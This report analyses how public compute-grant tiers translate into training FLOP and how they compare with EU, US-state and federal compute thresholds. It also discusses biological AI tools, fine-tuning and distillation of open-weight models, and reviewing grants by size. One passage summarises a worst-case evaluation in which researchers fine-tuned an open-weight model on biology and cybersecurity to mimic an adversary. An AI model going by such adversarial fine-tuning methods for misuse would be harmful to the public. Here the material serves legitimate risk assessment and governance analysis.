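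For the three largest runs, the formula overestimates by 26–37%. All three estimates would still meet the standard in EU law, under which the European Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, which looks optimistic compared with these runs.

For Lucie, however, the formula overestimates the amount of training about eightfold. The hours may cover more than the final run, or the training may have been very inefficient. All four errors are overestimates. A grant's GPU-hours are fairly good evidence of the most training it could support, but much weaker evidence of how much takes place. For a programme worried about large training runs, overestimating is safer than underestimating, so 40% is a sensible assumption for comparing tiers.

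### What the tiers buy

An ACCESS credit is worth about one core-hour on an ordinary processor, so credits must be converted into hours on DeltaAI. The Illinois figure of 11,250 DeltaAI hours could cover all of a Discover project's credits or only the half that ACCESS releases at the start, in which case the full amount would be 22,500 hours. The table shows both possibilities.

INCITE awards also need converting, because INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* gives the same range of node-hours for two different machines, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois. Each Frontier node has four AMD MI250X GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 383 trillion operations a second, while each Aurora node has six of the Intel chips used in Dawn. A node-hour on Aurora can therefore provide about three times as much training as one on Frontier.

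| Tier | Largest usual grant | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Multiple of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | 4–9 × 10²¹ | 0.04–0.09 |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.14 |
| ACCESS Discover | 1.5 million credits | 1.6–3.2 × 10²² | 0.16–0.32 |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | 2.9 × 10²² | 0.29 |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 3 million credits | 3.2–6.4 × 10²² | 0.32–0.64 |
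| EuroHPC Fast Lane, A100-class chips | 50,000 GPU-hours | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.22 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, H100-class chips | 50,000 GPU-hours | 7.1 × 10²² | 0.71 |
| UK Innovator (closed January 2026) | 150,000 GPU-hours | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 |
| UK open access call | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
| INCITE on Frontier | 2 million node-hours | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 44 |
| INCITE on Aurora | 2 million node-hours | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 140 |

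The low tiers can provide enough compute for a complete training run. *Deep Ignorance* reports a run of about 15,600 GPU-hours, which comes to about 3 × 10²² FLOP. That many hours would fit within Britain's Rapid Access limit.

The INCITE rows are the least certain. Developers have written and tuned most AI software for Nvidia chips, so teams may achieve less than 40% on Frontier and Aurora. At 20%, the Aurora award would provide 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. INCITE also supports a lot of scientific simulation, which doesn't train models. But INCITE says individual awards may exceed 2 million node-hours if applicants are very explicit about why they need so much.

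### The legal thresholds

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which a law or policy imposes duties. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act matter most for public programmes because they are the lowest that apply to developers in general.

The first threshold is 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more compute than this is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication, since a model that does just one narrow task would not count. The Commission chose the figure after looking at eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It had proposed 10²² but raised the figure after a public consultation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead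 of 2 August deadline*. Even a Gateway grant on Isambard-AI would have been enough to exceed the proposed threshold.

The second EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does. Both sets of duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

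The duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. A team that trains a model on a public grant might count as a provider if it publishes the model, but probably wouldn't if it never releases it. Some open-source releases are exempt from part of the rules, which would help many academic teams.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond FLOPs*, a legal survey by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, explains that every developer above this threshold has some safety and transparency duties, and that those with annual revenue over $500 million have more. The state's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition is still suitable. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also lists which companies to cover among the choices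 California has to make.

New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state opened a registration portal in November 2026. Developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe what appears to be an earlier test, which also required the training to have cost over $100 million. They add that the Act covers models made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation takes far less computation, so a FLOP threshold alone would usually miss it. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

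The revenue tests mean that a university would escape most of these state rules even if it somehow reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

The US federal government had a general reporting threshold until January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. A Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies still sets thresholds by training compute. It prohibits certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if trained mainly on biological sequence data, and requires investors to report other deals involving systems above 10²³.

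### How many GPU-hours reach each threshold?

Turning the formula round gives the number of GPU-hours at which a grant could reach each line.

| Threshold | Status in December 2026 | H100-class GPU-hours at 40% | A100-class GPU-hours at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³: EU, general-purpose model | In force, indicative | 70,000 | 220,000 |
| 10²³: US order, biological data | Revoked | 70,000 | 220,000 |
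| 10²⁵: EU, systemic risk | In force | 7 million | 22 million |
| 10²⁶: California, SB 53 | In force | 70 million | 220 million |
| 10²⁶: New York, RAISE Act | Registration due by 1 January 2027 | 70 million | 220 million |
| 10²⁶: US order, all models | Revoked | 70 million | 220 million |

The lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is within easy reach of public programmes. Seventy thousand GPU-hours is seven Gateway grants, close to the bottom of Britain's open access range and not far above the Fast Lane limit. A team that matched the 56% utilisation in *Deep Ignorance* would reach 10²³ FLOP with almost exactly 50,000 H100-hours. The threshold is used to identify ordinary general-purpose models, and crossing it brings mostly paperwork, so reaching it doesn't mean that a Fast Lane project is risky.

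The old biological threshold is more relevant to safety. Under the revoked order, an American company would have had to report a mainly biological model that took more than about 70,000 H100-class GPU-hours to train. Britain's open access call offers up to twenty times as much, and BriCS lists engineering biology and medical research among its priority areas. Most such projects are presumably harmless and useful. But if the order's threshold was sensible, public grants in this area are already large enough to matter for safety.

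The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is far above all the British and European limits in the table. Even a 1.4-million-hour grant would provide just under 10²⁵ FLOP if every chip ran at its full 8-bit speed throughout, which is impossible in practice. Only INCITE could plausibly pass the threshold, with a full-size award on Aurora and utilisation above about 28%.

Training runs on public machines can come close to the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by other routes. Apertus reached two-thirds of it on Alps, through a national initiative in which the computing centre's engineers worked with the team for months. A project of that size needs so much help that the centre's staff will know a good deal about it, whatever information the application form requires.

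Reaching the 10²⁶ threshold would require training a single model on all of Isambard-AI for nearly eighteen months, so programmes can safely leave it out when they design their tiers.

### Why the thresholds drift

The same number of FLOP trains a better model each year because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs also save computation. A threshold that once marked the most capable models therefore gradually comes to mark average ones, and models as capable as the earlier leaders can be trained with less computation than the threshold.

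Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that there are reasons to raise legal thresholds as well as to lower them. Regulators may learn that models just above a threshold pose little risk. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers will cross the threshold and be burdened by a rule meant for a few rich companies. Heim and Koessler also note that improvements made after the main training run can match the gain from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, while usually adding only about 1% to the computation.

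*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found that the link between training compute and ability had already weakened. Newer systems gain much of their skill by reasoning for longer when they answer a question, or by learning from data that other models produce. The study recommends using thresholds to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, and reviewing the figure regularly. The AI Act allows the figure to be updated.

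A fixed threshold also covers more models over time because developers are spending more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such thresholds will cover. It assumes that the computing used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and that 30–40% of it will go to training models for release. It then divides that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table shows the central forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

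| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The early counts fit the forecast reasonably well. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, had found 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025, two of them above 10²⁶. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, there would have been about 55 by the end of 2025, which is more than the central forecast but within its range. Kumar and Manning warn that their central figures are probably too low, because their list includes only notable models.

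Many more models exceed the lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be. A public programme that gave extra scrutiny to every project capable of 10²³ FLOP would be applying it to a scale of training that developers had already reached at least 200 times by mid-2025.

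Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, keeping a regulator's workload steady. But it would be little use to public programmes, because it would soon be far above the size of any of their grants. The central forecast has two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, which would put the threshold above 10²⁶ FLOP.

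Tiers measured in GPU-hours also drift, becoming more permissive as chips get faster. At 40% utilisation, a GB200 needs about 28,000 hours to reach 10²³ FLOP, compared with 70,000 for an H100. If a programme replaced its H100s with GB200s and kept a 50,000-hour limit for quick approval, the most training a project could do under that limit would rise from 7 × 10²² to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Quick approval would then cover training runs above the EU's lower threshold.

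## Does a larger grant mean more dangerous work?

Quick approval for a training run above 10²³ FLOP is worrying only if larger runs are more dangerous. They probably are when they train new general-purpose models, because the leading developers have needed far more computation for each generation. But few public grants are large enough to train a model as capable as those already free to download, and several kinds of hazardous work need very little computation. Grant size is therefore a reasonable warning sign only for the very largest grants.

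### Why scale matters

The argument that larger grants allow more dangerous work rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and its loss, a score for how badly it predicts data. More computation lowers the loss fairly steadily, and models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, including ones that people could misuse. Heim and Koessler add that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so their failures do more damage.

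They also admit that every relationship in this chain is imprecise. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly even though the loss falls smoothly. The relationship between ability and risk is weaker still, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can defend itself.

Still, building a leading model takes a lot of compute. The company Reflection released Beam in November 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, and it competes with larger open-weight models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it uses 23.4 billion parameters for any one token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.3 million hours on H100-class chips, well over the largest British grant. Reflection then spent four weeks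 on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This stage used about 10,500 newer GPUs for a total of about 7 million GPU-hours, and the model was still improving when it ended.

If the main danger is a new model with abilities nobody has seen before, it will come from runs of this size or larger. The billion-parameter model that a team could train with a Gateway grant would be far weaker than Beam, which the team could download for free.

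### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely. Compute is especially useful for this because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities or count its users. Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

They also argue that compute is a hard measure to cheat on, because a developer who uses less of it with the same design and training method gets a less capable model. Since a run ten times as large costs about ten times as much, a high threshold applies mainly to companies that can afford the paperwork.

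But they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would limit what a threshold can trigger. Crossing one should lead to steps that impose little burden, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model. Decisions about which safeguards a model needs should mostly wait for the test results, although a developer might take precautions in the meantime and drop them if they prove unnecessary. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does.

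A programme that followed this advice would use the size of a request to decide who answers questions about misuse, but would not refuse anyone because of size alone. The argument applies only to very large requests. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the most advanced models at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and called a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ very cautious. Only INCITE awards and the top of Britain's open access call reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is meant to let smaller models through, so it gives no reason to treat a request for 50,000 GPU-hours as more dangerous than one for 10,000.

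Grant size is also a worse measure of danger than the size of a training run, because a team can spend a grant on simulations or divide it among many runs (200 in Michael and Middelkoop's example). Large language models trained on public machines, such as BLOOM and Apertus, are among the best-documented models. Under a rule based on grant size, reviewers would examine these projects first.

### Hooker's critique

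Heim and Koessler were partly answering Hooker, who called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker's main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

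These comparisons show that developers had learned to make better small models, but they are weaker evidence about computation than they seem. The computation used in training depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. BLOOM trained on relatively little text, and a model with 8 billion parameters would use as much computation as BLOOM if it trained on about 8 trillion tokens. Some of the successful small models may have had long training runs that used a lot of computation.

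Hooker is more convincing on biology. The model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the US order's biological threshold of 10²³ FLOP about sixfold, but it did not appear more dangerous than earlier models. Galactica could also work with biological sequences, but the threshold probably did not apply to it because most of its training data was not biological.

Hooker also complained that no model in use had reached the order's general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but that was out of date within a year.

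Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure but say the alternatives are worse. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* considers thresholds one of the best available ways to identify models for further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold, start-ups would have to pay for safety tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Kumar and Manning, who showed how quickly fixed thresholds go out of date, also consider them useful as a first filter.

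The point about start-ups is a good one in lawmaking, where the alternative is to make thousands of small developers run expensive tests. It matters much less for a grant programme, because every applicant already fills in a form and another question or two would take a few minutes.

### Biological models

Biology is the clearest case of sensitive work that needs little computation. Many biological models are specialised tools that, for example, predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that such tools need about a hundred times less computation than general-purpose models, and they are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for these tools at all. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also treats this as an open question. It explains that specialised tools might help an expert do something new, whereas the worry about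 chatbots is that they might help an unskilled person do something experts can already do.

The largest recent survey is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP among the models whose developers reported enough to estimate it. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 10¹⁷ FLOP in about four minutes. A Gateway grant of 1.4 × 10²² FLOP would be enough to train any model in the lower five of those seven orders of magnitude.

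Epoch AI concludes that computation is not the main constraint on biological models, and that it may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. The supply of good data seems to matter more. This is a judgement about the field rather than a measured correlation, since Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small share of the models. But Epoch AI usually focuses on computation, so it has no obvious reason to understate its importance. Its earlier analysis, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that training compute in biology rose quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

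RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index that rates 57 leading tools by how dangerous they might be. The index, built with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, put 13 of them in its "Red" category, for high concern, and another 15 in "Amber", for a case-by-case assessment. The ratings depend on what a tool can do, not on the amount of computation behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which seems to draw on the same index, says that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, which would be eight of the 13, were fully open source.

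Public programmes should pay attention to who makes these models, because universities produce the vast majority of the published ones and university researchers are the main users of public machines. Few of these researchers check for misuse. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models and documented risk assessments for 2.5%, and the leading general-purpose chatbots accounted for more than half of each group. Most of the rest are presumably harmless, and a protein model for designing better enzymes may need no safeguards, but in most cases nobody has recorded whether safeguards are needed.

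Size-based review would catch some biological work. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, which learn from large collections of biological sequences, take about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised ones. xTrimoPGLM, whose training compute was six times the old biological threshold, would need more than 400,000 H100-class hours, well inside Britain's open access range. But developers of the largest models are more likely to have considered the risks. Evo 2's developers, who built one of the biggest, assessed its dangers before release and left certain viral sequences out of its training data. Reviewing only large biological projects would therefore focus scrutiny on the teams that need it least.

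### Starting from someone else's model

Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to cheat on assumes that a developer trains a model from scratch. Someone who downloads Beam benefits from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training that Reflection paid for, and none of it appears in a grant application.

A team can adapt such a model with further training, often called fine-tuning. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. For a model like Beam, 1% would be about 23,000 H100-class hours, less than half the Fast Lane limit. Fine-tuning can take much less. The final stage of DeepSeek-V3's training, for example, took half as many GPU-hours as a Gateway grant provides.

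Heim and Koessler left fine-tuning out of their thresholds partly because it used so little compute. That is no longer true for leading developers, since Reflection's reinforcement learning probably took about three times as many GPU-hours as the training before it. Heim and Koessler also thought it impractical for a regulator to follow every team that adapts a published model. That difficulty doesn't apply to a grant programme, because the teams it would need to follow are its own applicants.

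*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how dangerous gpt-oss, OpenAI's first large open-weight model in years, could become with more training. Before the model's release, the researchers trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, as a skilled adversary might who could improve such a model but not build one from scratch. It improved substantially on several biology tests and hardly at all in cybersecurity. Overall, it remained behind o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as the original gpt-oss.

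This is fairly reassuring about that model. The assumed budget also counts against the small-compute argument, because Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with millions of dollars to spend on GPU time. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, the low price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a million dollars buys about 560,000 hours, equal to 56 Gateway grants. But Wallace and colleagues do not say how much of such a budget their own training used, so the same result may have been possible for much less.

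The result also depends on which model the adversary starts from, and open-weight models have improved since August 2025. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on a test of molecular biology. All 13 scored above 43%, while human experts had a median of less than 33% on questions matched to their specialities. Beam came eighth, and the best model scored 59%. The test consists of written questions and doesn't show that a model could guide anyone through an experiment. But a team with a small grant can now start from a much better model than gpt-oss, for the same number of hours.

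Distillation can take even less computation. Suppose a team trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens written by a stronger model. The second formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 340 H100-class hours. A bigger project might use a hundred times as much text and still need only 34,000 hours. If the team buys the text from a company that runs the stronger model, producing it uses none of the grant's computing time. However, the new model can learn only from what the stronger one will write, and a well-protected model will refuse many dangerous requests.

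Finally, a team can use a lot of computation to run an existing model instead of training one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could undermine training-compute thresholds, because a model below the threshold may match one above it if it spends longer on each problem. But if a model as capable as GPT-4 were given 100,000 times its usual computation, it might be unable to use most of it. Wallace and colleagues tried several ways of letting their models work longer or try again, and gained very little.

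Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the chips achieve 10% of their peak speed, a Gateway grant would produce about 76 billion tokens with a model like Beam, roughly the length of half a million books. Size tiers have one advantage here, because legal thresholds based on training FLOP don't cover running a model, while a computing centre counts every GPU-hour, whatever the chip is doing. A team that wanted to run a model on hundreds of GPUs for months would have to request a large allocation.

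### Other obstacles to harm

A hazardous project that needs little computation can still be hard, because someone who wants to cause harm with biology also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The best evidence on skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete standard laboratory tasks without a teacher. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without some of the usual safety filters.

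The models made no clear difference. Of the people who had access to them, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who didn't. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group did get further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

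The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group finished that the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial also tested mid-2025 models with novices, who lacked the practical skill that an expert using a specialised biological tool already has.

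AI models already outperform most experts at biology tasks done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three biology tasks that also require software skills, and every agent did better than the median human expert. SecureBio, a non-profit that tracks these abilities, also finds that the leading models have passed its expert baselines and are still improving. AI therefore seems to be reducing the need for expertise faster in planning and design than in laboratory work.

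Governments can strengthen the remaining barriers directly. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises a RAND report with nine measures, including restricting access to the materials for a weapon and protecting sensitive biological tools and datasets. Such measures would work the same way whether a project used 100 GPU-hours or a million.

All of this should make programme managers less alarmed about small biological projects, but it isn't a reason to consider large ones more dangerous. It applies mainly to biology. A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so a capable model removes more of the difficulty of carrying one out.

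### What does a refusal prevent?

An applicant who is refused a grant can often do the work elsewhere. At $1.80 per GPU-hour, renting 10,000 GPU-hours costs $18,000, and renting the Fast Lane maximum costs $90,000. Prices have changed since 2024, but a small company or a criminal group could raise sums like these. Many biological models don't need a rented cluster. A single A100 at 40% utilisation can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a week, enough to train the smaller models in Epoch AI's survey. Many university laboratories own a similar chip.

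Renting the computing time in the largest British grant would cost about $2.5 million. Few academic teams have that much, so a refusal would probably end the project. This may be the best safety argument for reviewing large requests more closely. Even if they are no more dangerous than small ones, the reviewers' decision is more likely to determine whether the project goes ahead. A refusal is least likely to stop the applicants who cause the most worry, since a hostile government could pay for the computing time itself.

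A review can also set conditions on a project instead of refusing it. Most researchers who build a hazardous tool probably mean no harm, and many would accept advice. A programme could ask a team to assess the risks before it publishes a model, or to leave certain data out. The team would have a reason to agree because it is getting free computing. Few biological models have any documented safeguards, so such conditions might do more good than the occasional refusal, and they would work just as well on small grants.

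A government may also decline to pay for dangerous work on principle, even if someone else will.

However, reviewers will sometimes turn down research that makes AI safer, because it can look much like the work they are trying to stop. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, dealt with dangerous training data, and Wallace and colleagues made a model more dangerous to decide whether OpenAI could release it. A reviewer who saw only an abstract might have rejected either project.

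The table shows which kinds of work would exceed a size threshold set at the Fast Lane maximum of 50,000 GPU-hours. The hours assume H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, or 10% for running a model.

| Type of work | Rough computation | GPU-hours | Caught above 50,000 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose model like Beam, before reinforcement learning | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 million | Yes |
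| New general-purpose model with 1 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP | 10,000 | No, but better models are free to download |
| Very large biological model, such as xTrimoPGLM | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 420,000 | Yes |
| Smaller biological model | 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP | A few minutes to 7,000 hours | No |
| Further training of an open-weight model like Beam, at 1% of the original computation | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 23,000 | No |
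| Further training with a budget of $1 million or more | 8 × 10²³ FLOP or more | 560,000 or more | Yes |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens from a stronger model | 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 340 | No |
| Running a model like Beam to produce 76 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10,000 | No, unless the team runs it at least five times as much |

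## How much does a programme gain by reviewing only its largest grants?

A programme that reviewed only the largest 5% of its grants would cover roughly two-thirds of the computing time it gives away, because a few projects receive most of it. The share of risk it would cover is less certain, because it depends on how risk grows with grant size. If a grant ten times as large carries ten times the risk, the review would cover about two-thirds of the risk as well. If it carries only about three times the risk, the review would cover 18%, and if size makes no difference, it would cover 5%.

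### Who gets the computing time

The best figures on time awarded, as opposed to time used, come from XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced in 2022. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) reports 13,226 allocations made between July 2011 and the end of 2016, mostly measured in hours on one processor core. The median was 50,000 hours, but a few very large allocations raised the mean to 590,000. The largest 1% of allocations accounted for 36% of the time awarded, the largest 5% for 69%, and the smallest quarter for 0.6%. The paper gives no figure for the largest 10%, but its other totals imply a share of about 75% or more.

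Simakov and colleagues count a project's time on each machine as a separate allocation, so a project with time on three machines appears three times. The shares would probably be even more unequal if each project were counted once.

The best source on usage is *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024), which covers the first 16 months of ACCESS. About 10% of the 11,500 users consumed about 90% of the computing. When usage is grouped by principal investigator, the top 10% of investigators accounted for just under 80%. The figure for investigators is the better guide to grants because grants go to principal investigators.

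GPUs still accounted for a fairly small part of the computing in both studies, so these figures mostly describe scientific simulation on ordinary processors. There is less evidence from GPU clusters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) followed 150 users of a university GPU cluster for ten days. Two of the 12 departments (chemistry, and chemical and biological engineering) reserved 61% of the GPU time, while computer science reserved 5%. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), 85% of GPU jobs used a single GPU. Both results fit the same uneven pattern, but neither study gives shares by grant.

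INCITE's awards are much more equal, since everyone who applies needs a very large machine. Among the first 54 of the 75 projects listed alphabetically in INCITE (2026), the three largest hold 17% of the node-hours and the five largest hold 24%. Reviewing only the largest few would therefore achieve little, but a programme with 75 awards can review them all.

| Records | Measure | Ranked by | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
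|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSEDE, 2011–2016 | Awards | Allocation | 36% | 69% | About 75% or more |
| ACCESS, 2022–2023 | Use | User | — | — | About 90% |
| ACCESS, 2022–2023 | Use | Principal investigator | — | — | Just under 80% |
| INCITE, 54 awards for 2026 | Awards | Project | — | 17% (top three) | 24% (top five) |

The largest award in the INCITE group goes to AuroraGPT, a project at Argonne National Laboratory to build language models for science with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. Its 3 million node-hours on Aurora could provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, twice the EU's upper threshold, although the team plans to build several models. A size-based review would sensibly start there. But the next two awards are for calculations in particle and nuclear physics, while a project to train a 400-billion-parameter language model on data about genes and proteins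 ranks about thirtieth by size. Nothing in that project's description suggests harm, but a reviewer looking for misuse would surely want to read it before the descriptions of the two physics projects.

### Awards that understate or overstate use

Simakov and colleagues found that 35% of XSEDE allocations went unused, including 55% of the smallest quarter but none of the 133 largest. This supports reviewing large grants first, because more than half of the effort spent reviewing the smallest quarter would have gone to projects that never used their time.

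A project can use more than its award, however. One XSEDE project was awarded 3 million core-hours on the Open Science Grid, a network of shared computers, but used over 60 million. That is more than twenty times its award and nearly three times the average award in the top 1%. Simakov and colleagues think the site's own policies probably allowed the overrun. A programme that sorts projects by award size needs to check that its machines enforce awards as limits.

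Canada's system has a larger gap. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada allocated 70% of its GPU capacity through the 2025 competition. Researchers without an award can use spare capacity on any machine at lower priority, and many groups reach or exceed the competition's minimum size this way. Even a perfect review of every competition award would therefore miss a good deal of computing.

The ACCESS Maximize tier allocates a large amount of computing time in total, but its individual GPU grants are moderate. ACCESS (2024) awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours and nearly 1.6 billion processor hours to 90 projects in one round. That averages about 44,000 GPU-hours per project, although projects that needed only CPUs would have taken none. Even with 4 million GPU-hours on H100-class chips, a single team could have done about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which is below the EU's threshold for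 systemic risk.

### The Pareto distribution

A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, as the tallest 5% of people account for only slightly more than 5% of everyone's combined height. Computing grants are, and the simplest model for them is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum size m and a tail index a, and the fraction of grants larger than some size x is:

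p = (m/x)^a

With an index of a = 1.16, about 45% of grants are more than twice the minimum size, and about 7% are more than ten times the minimum. A lower index means more very large grants.

To find how much computation the largest grants hold, multiply the number of grants at each size by that size and add up everything above x. Dividing by the same sum for all grants gives (m/x)^(a−1). Since m/x equals p^(1/a), the top fraction p holds:

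Share of computation = p^(1−1/a)

For a = 1.16, the exponent is about 0.138, and 0.05 raised to that power is 0.66, so the top 5% of grants account for 66% of the computation. The top 20% account for 80%, which is the "80/20 rule".

The XSEDE figures match this model well for the top 5% of grants, whose 69% share corresponds to an index of 1.14, but less well elsewhere. The model gives the top 1% a share of 53%, but their share in the records is 36%, which corresponds to an index of about 1.29. At the top quarter, the index is about 1.05. The largest awards are smaller than the model predicts, probably because machines have a maximum capacity and committees tend to trim the largest requests. The model is good enough for comparing policies, but a programme setting a cutoff should use its own records.

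### From computation to risk

Suppose that a grant's risk is proportional to its size raised to the power g. When g is 1, a grant ten times as large is ten times as risky. When g is 0.5, it is about three times as risky, and when g is 0, size makes no difference. Adding up risk in place of computation gives:

Share of risk covered = p^(1−g/a), for g less than a

The table uses a = 1.16. It includes a negative value of g, which would mean that smaller grants are riskier.

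| Grants reviewed | g = 1 | g = 0.5 | g = 0 | g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% | 53% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Largest 5% | 66% | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| Largest 10% | 73% | 27% | 10% | 4% |
| Largest 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The share of risk that a review covers depends far more on g than on a. When g is 0.5, reviewing the top 5% of grants covers between 16% and 21% of the risk across the range of a in the XSEDE data (1.05 to 1.29). At a = 1.16, raising g from 0.5 to 1 more than triples the coverage. A programme manager therefore can't tell whether a size-based review is worthwhile from the distribution of time alone.

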